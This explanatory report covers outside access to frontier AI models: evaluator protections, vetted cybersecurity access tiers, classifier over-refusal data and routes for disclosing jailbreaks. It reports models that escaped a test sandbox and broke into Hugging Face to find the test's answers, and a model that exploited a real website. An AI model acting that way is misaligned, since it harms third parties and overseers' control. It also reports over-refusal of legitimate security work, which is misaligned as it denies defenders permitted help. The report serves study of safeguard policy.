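After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to the models' reasoning where available. The exception for similar or safer models also applies. Companies must also publish the criteria they use to select applicants.

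The Code forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the evaluators get something close to both promises in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

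This protection is valuable, but it covers only people the company has accepted as evaluators. The chemistry student in the previous section would have to apply and meet the company's criteria. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are also open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues propose their own interpretation, which matches black-box, grey-box and white-box access to three standards named in the Code.

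A regulator that can demand access depends less on a company's goodwill. Draft EU rules from April 2026 would let the Commission evaluate a model using its weights and every level of access that the company gives its employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and supports the change. Individual researchers would gain no access from these rules, but the Commission could check claims that a company would rather not have examined.

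### The cost of letting more people in

Companies have good reasons not to give deep access to everyone who asks. A criminal with a helpful-only model would not need a jailbreak. Someone who can study a classifier closely may learn how to get past it and could leak the method, even by accident. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry one company's trade secrets to another. Each arrangement also takes time from staff who understand the systems, and smaller companies may have few of them.

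Honest testers can also cause harm. OpenAI has described an outside cybersecurity test in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access. A mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share a name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used login details for it.

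Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks of leaks and misuse with methods that other industries already use. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person to the information they need, record what they do, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Providing access would still take staff time, and some of these measures would add to it. They suggest standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every test from scratch, and a single staff member to coordinate the work.

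The risks also depend on the level of access. Promising not to suspend a researcher who is studying biased answers gives them little they couldn't get by opening another account. Giving someone a helpful-only model with advanced knowledge of biology is far more dangerous, so it is reasonable to check who will use it and how they will protect it. Someone other than the company could do those checks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Evaluators would then depend less on pleasing the companies they test, although a company could still refuse them access unless a law or contract required it.

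## Should vetted security professionals get models with fewer restrictions?

Most security professionals who want a less restricted model want help finding and fixing flaws in other systems, such as a bank's website or a hospital's network, rather than to test the model itself. The model's safeguards sometimes block this work. It makes sense to give these professionals more access than the public gets once someone has checked who they are. It is harder to say how strict the checks should be, and what to do about defenders who fail them or never apply.

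### When a defender and a thief ask for the same thing

Suppose an engineer finds what looks like a flaw in an online shop's payment system. It may be harmless in practice, for instance because it depends on a rare configuration. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. So the engineer asks a model for an exploit to run on a test copy of the shop before and after the repair, but a thief could send the same request.

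After relaunching Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. They include writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, and hiding an attack from security software.
- High-risk dual uses could do great harm but are also everyday work for professionals. They include penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
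- Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses carry little or no risk, such as writing secure code, installing patches, taking malicious software apart to study it, and responding to an attack.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last. The classifiers let many low-risk requests through but still block a large fraction of them.

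Most of the difficulty is in the high-risk category, where Anthropic acknowledges that only context separates a legitimate request from a criminal one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier can't determine either from the request, so Anthropic blocks the whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. The prohibited category has the same problem to a lesser degree, because defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it.

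The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests also changes. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only while other widely available models can't find it, so the same request can become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. Someone looking for unknown flaws can't tell in advance whether the ones they find will count as high-risk.

Telling a model that the work is authorised doesn't prove it, because a thief can type the same sentence. It may even make the model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how three models from 2024 handled 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a US college competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, against 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission when they were asking for something riskier, but refusals fell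 to 13.7% when the researchers removed those phrases and sent the same tasks again. Newer models may treat such claims more sensibly, but they still can't verify them from the text of a chat, so someone has to check the person separately.

### The safety margin and what it costs

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks that look almost innocent. It also limits the effect of jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless work.

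Anthropic made the safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the model's temporary withdrawal in June 2026, the company added a classifier that flags additional harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users often get a worse answer rather than none.

A stricter filter can turn away many more honest users for each attacker it stops. Suppose 10,010 people ask a model for help with security in one week, and 10 of them are attackers. A lenient filter stops 8 attackers and turns away 2% of the honest users, or 200 people, which is 25 for each attacker stopped. A stricter filter stops 9 attackers but turns away 10% of the honest users, or 1,000 people, which is about 111 for each attacker stopped. Even this average understates the effect of switching filters, because the company turns away 800 more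 honest users to stop one more attacker.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the ninth attacker would have done. If the attacker would have shut down a hospital, sending 800 people to a weaker model seems justified. If the attacker could get the same help from another model an hour later, the company has inconvenienced 800 people for very little benefit. Vetting makes the stricter filter easier to justify. If the company can verify half of the honest users and exempt them, the filter turns away only 500 people and still stops 9 attackers, provided that no attacker passes the check.

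Few figures show how often model restrictions affect security professionals. Anthropic's early data showed fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions falling back to a weaker model, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but that average includes people who use the model for essays or spreadsheets. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic tells people doing even routine cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates". Cybersecurity is also not among the categories in which the company says its classifiers produce the fewest false positives.

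Some of the mistakes affect work that Anthropic never meant to block. Matt Suiche, a long-time security researcher, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that just asking Fable for secure code led to a downgrade. Secure coding and taking malware apart are both on Anthropic's benign list, yet in October the company warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models.

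Campbell and colleagues found that the three older models used in the competition refused 12.2% of all the students' requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about malware, but none about reading logs. The researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so outright refusals were less common than these figures. Suiche suspected that Fable's filter reacted to keywords. In the older models, however, a request's overall resemblance to other refused requests predicted refusals much better than particular words did, so rewording may not help a defender much.

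In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was responding to a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the leading hosted models blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But a smaller organisation without its own powerful computers might not have been able to save that time.

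A company can adjust its safeguards after launch to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change to the company's biology classifier that made it block far fewer of them than at launch.

### How the vetting works

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer approved users several levels of access. The table shows the tiers each company offered in late 2026.

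| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
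| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations that had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). At first, partners had to keep what they learned within their own organisations. Anthropic later let them warn others at risk, including regulators and open-source maintainers, as reported in The Next Web's *Project Glasswing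 partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Glasswing members are now moving to the top tier of a broader scheme that accepts applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions. Applicants describe their security work through a portal and ask Anthropic to verify them as individuals or organisations. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing, at least every seven days, the keys that let software use the model.

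For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices, and it must prove its expertise. An established testing firm can prove its expertise with a single document, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a document must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and show evidence of recent work for a client. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each new organisation together with the US government.

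Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with cybersecurity safeguards relaxed according to their tier. Anthropic still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. It lists fewer examples of these forbidden activities than it does for Fable 5's prohibited category, which suggests that approved testers can do some things the public can't do at all. Security firms mostly work for customers, but they need separate approval to use this access for that work.

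Anthropic requires most approved users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for the company's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one during the review. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic itself judges the new application. It can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

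OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check, which includes a government ID according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Organisations describe their work and security capabilities, and OpenAI checks Red applicants more strictly. Approved users still have to switch the access on.

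The Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on several general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. The Red tier relaxes them on that model too and adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or combining several exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it.

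Blue made so little difference because it removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still leads it to refuse. The test didn't measure the ordinary defensive work that Blue is for, so Blue may be much more useful than these figures suggest. But an independent researcher who needs to write exploits gains little from Blue and can't apply for Red.

OpenAI monitors how approved customers use the models, and approval alone doesn't exempt anyone from data retention. If someone misuses a customer's access and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limit on liability. This gives organisations a strong financial reason to supervise their staff, though some government bodies are exempt from the rule.

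Applicants have little recourse if OpenAI refuses them. They can retry if the system offers another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In one case, the company found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue users affected. It apologised but told them to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back. Approved users have more recourse if the safeguards still block their work, because they can send support the details of the request and explain why it was defensive.

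### Complaints from defenders

In November 2026 a product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude found a mistake that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer objected to waiting days for approval, sending a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention for permission to protect a service they already controlled. They instead confirmed and fixed the problem with open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3.

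Some of these objections are weaker than others, since organisations can keep certain data exemptions and the wait for basic access may be short. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But Anthropic says people can use its ordinary models to find flaws in their own code, so the researcher arguably should not have needed approval. An application process is a poor remedy for a classifier's mistakes, because people who only occasionally do security work are unlikely to apply.

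Approved users also complain that the models are inconsistent. Antipov reports that the same request may get a full answer one day and a partial answer or a refusal on another. An employee of a smartphone parts maker that had no vetted access said the model stopped as soon as it detected a security task. Other firms avoid hosted models for their most sensitive work, whatever the safeguards, because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want to send it to anyone.

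The same complaints apply to OpenAI's 11-day ban of the researcher who reverse-engineered the software on their own television. Daybreak's rules allow work on systems the user owns, so the owner of a television could qualify.

The rules for the higher tiers favour larger teams, though Anthropic has made some allowance for small ones. A two-person testing firm may qualify for Red Team Access if it has certificates and a recent client. A freelancer with the same skills can't, unless they apply as a business with its own record of finding flaws. Independent bug hunters can get Defense Access, and Anthropic counts their own bounty work as internal use. Defense Access covers confirming a suspected flaw, but exploit development is in the tier above.

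These decisions also affect competition between security firms. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Large firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build OpenAI's less restricted models into the products they sell, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, and decides which other firms may build products on the same models. Nobody has shown that Anthropic favours itself, but a rejected competitor could reasonably wonder whether it does.

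Claude Security could help teams that don't pass the stricter checks. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to it in August 2026 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The product returns only certain results, such as a flaw or a suggested patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A person must approve each fix. Limiting the output this way makes it less important to know who the user is, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs an exploit to test a fix.

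### Broad access or caution?

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, thinks AI companies have become too cautious. In her firm's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so safeguards that interrupt them directly weaken defenders, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. She says the danger comes from the flaws, which remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

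She also cites the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. Later, she helped renegotiate international controls on hacking software that would have required export licences for sharing urgent information during an attack. Both cases show how rules aimed at attackers can harm defenders. The comparison with encryption works better for finding flaws than for writing exploits, because encryption mostly protects the person using it, while an exploit helps whoever has it.

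Moussouris wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders. She predicted that most organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic has opened Mythos models to individuals who pass its basic checks, although many defenders will still not apply.

Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it unusually attractive to criminals. Fable 5 shares the same underlying model, and Anthropic accepted that it would block more legitimate requests so that everyone could use the model's other abilities. Blocking fewer of them might therefore have delayed the release for all users, including defenders.

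OpenAI also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may do damage without a malicious user. The attack on Hugging Face was an example. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* explains that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could write exploits with their safety filters off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The incident supports both sides of the debate, because models without safeguards carried out the attack and safeguards on other models slowed the people investigating it.

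Better isolation might have prevented that attack, but no identity check would have, because the staff running the test were authorised to do so. OpenAI now advises Daybreak customers to run security work away from the open internet and to monitor what the models do. These precautions seem at least as important as identity checks.

Much of the disagreement between Moussouris and the companies depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of what attackers can already get. The US government estimate put a leading open-weight model about eight months behind in cybersecurity, which suggests a useful but temporary lead. A company can use that time to let vetted defenders find and repair flaws before most attackers have similar tools. This is a good reason to restrict the newest abilities and relax the limits as other models catch up, but not to block work that older models already do well.

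Anthropic's four categories follow this logic, since they treat finding a flaw as high-risk only if other models can't find it. But the classifier it added in June blocks a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, gave access only to routine defensive work. Moussouris is more persuasive on that point. The companies have a stronger case for limiting automatic exploit-writing to vetted users.

There is very little evidence about misuse by vetted users, which would help settle how strict the check should be. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Neither company appears to have published how many approved users it has removed or how many honest applicants it has turned away. Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple products, mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos. If those reports are right, the companies also have to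 worry about outsiders getting into approved accounts. Physical security keys and short-lived software keys make that harder, but only monitoring is likely to catch an approved user who turns to crime.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to track how often models refuse their legitimate security work and to plan around the results. Hugging Face recommends having a capable open-weight model tested and ready before an attack, because even a two-day wait for approval is too long once an attack is under way.

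## Where can a researcher report a jailbreak, and who else hears of it?

Many companies that sell AI products don't name anyone to receive reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 of these companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI-related flaws. The largest developers do better, but several still have no suitable route for reporting a serious jailbreak, and the routes that pay require the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

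### What 264 companies accept

The three University of Edinburgh researchers found companies to study in the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, which cover nine categories. They used these lists because many firms advertise themselves as AI companies while using very little AI. They then searched for policies on the main bounty platforms, on the companies' own websites and in the standard file where many sites publish a security contact. They found 168 policies and sorted them by topic, such as what testers may attack and how quickly the company promises to reply.

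About 40% of the 264 companies ran a bug bounty and 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme. Another 21 companies gave only an email address or something similar. The other 96 had no channel, although about a quarter of them published a general statement about their security.

The study's 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions in the policies. Companies accepted jailbreaks in three of these cases and excluded them in eight. About 1% of all 264 companies expressly invited reports of jailbreaks, and most of the others did not say whether they accepted them.

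Companies were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their own property or their customers' data. They accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all nine policies that mentioned it, and of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, in nine of ten cases. They also accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, in 10 of 14 cases. But they accepted reports of hallucinations, where a model invents false information, in only one of seven.

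Companies that explained why they excluded an AI flaw most often said that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Others said that the behaviour was normal for a language model or that they couldn't reproduce it consistently. GitHub accepted some low risks to keep its product usable, and OpenAI wrote that some problems "cannot be fixed directly".

These figures are a poor guide to the leading chatbots. The largest group in the sample sold platforms for data science, and 68% of that group had no reporting channel. Many of those products are harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot. Among the companies that make the models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. The figures also stop in August 2025, and they describe written policies, not what happens when someone sends in a report.

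A company can also welcome reports about AI in general while refusing reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues identified nine "active supporters", including Google, Microsoft and Meta, which encouraged reports of AI flaws and explained in detail what they wanted. Yet Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks. The study's 2026 version takes its title, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, from Google's explanation for handling abuse reports separately from ordinary bugs.

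Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents. Most involved unsafe content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. The database probably overstates the share of content problems, because it relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, and they can spot an offensive answer more easily than a stolen file. But people who notice content problems still need somewhere to report them.

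### The routes each developer offers

Suppose a biologist working alone finds a universal jailbreak that makes several leading chatbots answer dangerous questions about viruses. The table lists the main routes that developers offered for reporting jailbreaks in 2026.

| Developer | Route | Who can use it | NDA | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | $35,000 |
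| Anthropic | Form for universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | No | Unpaid |
| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| OpenAI | Biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000 |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Anyone | None mentioned | Unpaid |
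| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |

To join either biological bounty, the biologist must apply and be accepted. Anthropic then gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. It pays more the more detailed and accurate the model's answers are. OpenAI's test has been narrower. To earn the full reward in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to be the first to find a single prompt that got all five questions answered in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

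In July, OpenAI (2026) made that temporary programme permanent for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The company's general bug bounty can pay far more, up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

If neither company accepts the biologist, the remaining options are much worse. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, with no mention of an application or an NDA. Anthropic's security bounty also gives an email address for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send this kind of jailbreak is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. But the form came with no commitment to reply, credit the finder or agree a publication date.

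The critics are closer to right about OpenAI. Its public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them. The biologist could argue that a jailbreak for dangerous biology meets that test. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are much milder, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Still, someone with a dangerous finding shouldn't have to rely on an exception to report it.

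The biologist would have an easier time if the jailbreak concerned cyberattacks. When Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

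Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats the two subjects differently. The US government's action against Fable 5 gave the company a strong reason to show that it could handle reports openly. The timing supports this explanation, but the two risks also differ. People can often patch software after an attack, but nobody can take back instructions for making a virus once they are released. That might justify keeping biological prompts and answers secret for longer, but it doesn't justify limiting who can report a problem.

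Google's feedback buttons are poorly suited to reporting a serious jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. Users can also fill in a form to report that an answer is illegal in their country, but Google warns on the form that it doesn't guarantee any action. The buttons may work for a single offensive answer, since many similar complaints could reveal a pattern, but they are much less useful for a method that unlocks hundreds of dangerous answers, because staff would see only one of them.

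SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. The screenshots included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

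This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But someone who reports a problem and hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, send more evidence or warn somebody else. Piao and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an earlier team told several companies how invisible changes to a text could mislead their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may make companies reluctant to acknowledge reports, but understaffing would produce the same silence.

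Knowing people at the companies helps to some extent. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, which has contacts at many of them. But the companies dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have both also had to contact acquaintances on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, which the biologist probably couldn't do.

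Published grades don't reflect these differences very well. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, whose criteria included bug bounties and disclosure, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, but someone with a cyber jailbreak would find Anthropic much easier to deal with than Google. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

### What participants in the bounties can't tell anyone

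Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may say that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the classifiers, which models they tested or who else took part. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under NDA.

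Anthropic's only stated reason for the requirement is to protect the programme's confidentiality, but some of these restrictions are easy to defend. A working prompt could help an attacker until the company fixes the problem. A detailed answer about a dangerous virus remains dangerous after the fix, because someone could use it without the model. The test questions would show an attacker what to ask. Anthropic also sometimes uses the programme to test classifiers it hasn't launched, and a participant who described one could help people prepare to get around it.

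Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy while a company repairs its model. But they object that these NDAs have no end date and cover much more than dangerous details, so in practice the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Neither the public nor policymakers can find out how often participants defeat the safeguards, or how long the companies take to respond. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers also has an interest in keeping quiet about those who succeeded.

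The restrictions can also stop a warning from reaching other companies. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. In its Responsible Disclosure Policy, Anthropic goes further and asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each one separately. But the published terms of the biological bounty contain no such exception. If the biologist joined it, they would apparently need Anthropic's consent to tell Google about the same jailbreak.

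A researcher who already knows that a jailbreak works on several chatbots should therefore ask, before signing anything, for written permission to tell the other companies. Someone who signs first and later discovers that the method works elsewhere has less bargaining power.

Anthropic faces no similar limit, because participants agree that it can use, store, share or publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research and related purposes. It could therefore warn its competitors on the day a report arrives, and it may well do so, but the finder has to trust that it will.

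Secrecy may also keep away the skilled people a bounty depends on. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that a participant in the GPT-5.5 bounty whose report OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet. One commenter with an interest in the field wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many good testers stay away.

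Some finders who don't report to a company will post their jailbreaks on social media, as many already do, and others might sell them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may prefer the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. This is a reason to pay finders well, which a company can do without permanently barring them from discussing what they found.

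The two authors would limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers. Participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. The authors also want bounties to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI had made its biological bounty permanent a few weeks before they published, but the wider scope they want is still missing.

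Retraining can bring a repaired jailbreak back, and another developer's model may still have the same weakness, so a company might argue that even a general description is risky. These are good reasons to leave out details and to check with other companies before publishing. But the current NDAs also forbid finders to say how many jailbreaks they reported, which model they tested and how long the repair took, none of which would help an attacker.

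### British advice on running a programme

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have published principles for companies that invite reports of jailbreaks. According to UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, they wanted to explore how far cybersecurity methods could reduce the risks of generative AI. They drew on the NCSC's guidance on software disclosure and AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They call a programme that pays for reports a "safeguard bypass bounty programme" and an unpaid one a "safeguard bypass disclosure programme".

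In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe explains that a company should have mature ways of managing security and handling disclosures before it asks for reports, because otherwise it may mishandle them. If it doesn't look for and fix weaknesses first, outsiders will spend time on problems that its own staff could have found, and the staff will have to answer duplicate reports.

The principles also include a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. The company can give each report a unique number and provide tools for copying and sharing the conversation. These tools matter more for a chatbot than for most software because a small change in the wording or earlier in the conversation can change the answer.

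By these principles, the two biological bounties have an unusually clear scope. Participants know which questions they must get the model to answer and, in OpenAI's case, under what conditions. Google's feedback buttons do badly on tracking because the sender gets no acknowledgement and can't follow the complaint. An email address can be adequate if someone replies with a reference number and a named contact. Barton-Cooper received an automated reply from xAI, but evidently got neither a reference number nor a named contact.

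Limiting the scope to five questions makes it easy for OpenAI to decide who has won, but it may also draw attention away from jailbreaks that work on other questions or take several prompts. The company has said it may pay smaller sums for partial successes, which reduces the problem. Anthropic's sliding scale gives participants more reason to report an imperfect jailbreak, although they have to trust the company's grading.

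The NCSC and AISI expect such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and to let more security researchers practise on AI systems. But they warn that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they left several questions open, including what rewards participants need, how public a programme should be and how companies should cooperate when an attack works on several models. Anthropic has handled openness differently in its two programmes, choosing an NDA for one and coordinated publication for the other.

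### Getting one report to every affected company

If the biologist's jailbreak works on a dozen services, filling in all their report forms could take a day or more. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) give this estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* and argue that the effort discourages people from reporting at all. Each company asks different questions and has its own categories of harm, and reporting to one doesn't make it faster to report to the next.

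At a 2024 workshop, researchers called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to pass reports on. Thirty-four experts in fields including machine learning, law and security developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al.). A co-author writing for Bugcrowd, which has a commercial interest in disclosure programmes, says the paper combines standard protections for researchers with shared reporting infrastructure and coordinated disclosure.

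These proposals depend on one another. A standard form saves little time if companies have no inbox for it, and researchers will send few reports to an inbox if they fear losing their accounts for doing so. Standard protections would also make it easier to pass a report along, because the finder wouldn't have to check each recipient's legal terms.

#### How FLARE-AI works

In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source website that puts much of the 2025 plan into practice. They first compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems differed widely in what they accepted, how many questions they included, and whether they allowed anonymous reports. Many did not collect details that recipients would need to judge how urgent a report was.

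FLARE-AI starts with a few questions about what happened and uses the answers to choose the rest of the form. The reporter doesn't have to know whether the problem counts as a "vulnerability" or an "incident". Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail may see up to 30. The site then suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases to report the problem to, and the reporter chooses among them. It also produces a file in a standard format that other systems can read.

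The short form should encourage more people to report, but its six answers may not be enough to show that a jailbreak is real. A biologist with good records can add the model version, settings and success rate in the optional fields. Someone who saw a dangerous answer once probably can't, so the company will have to do more to verify the report.

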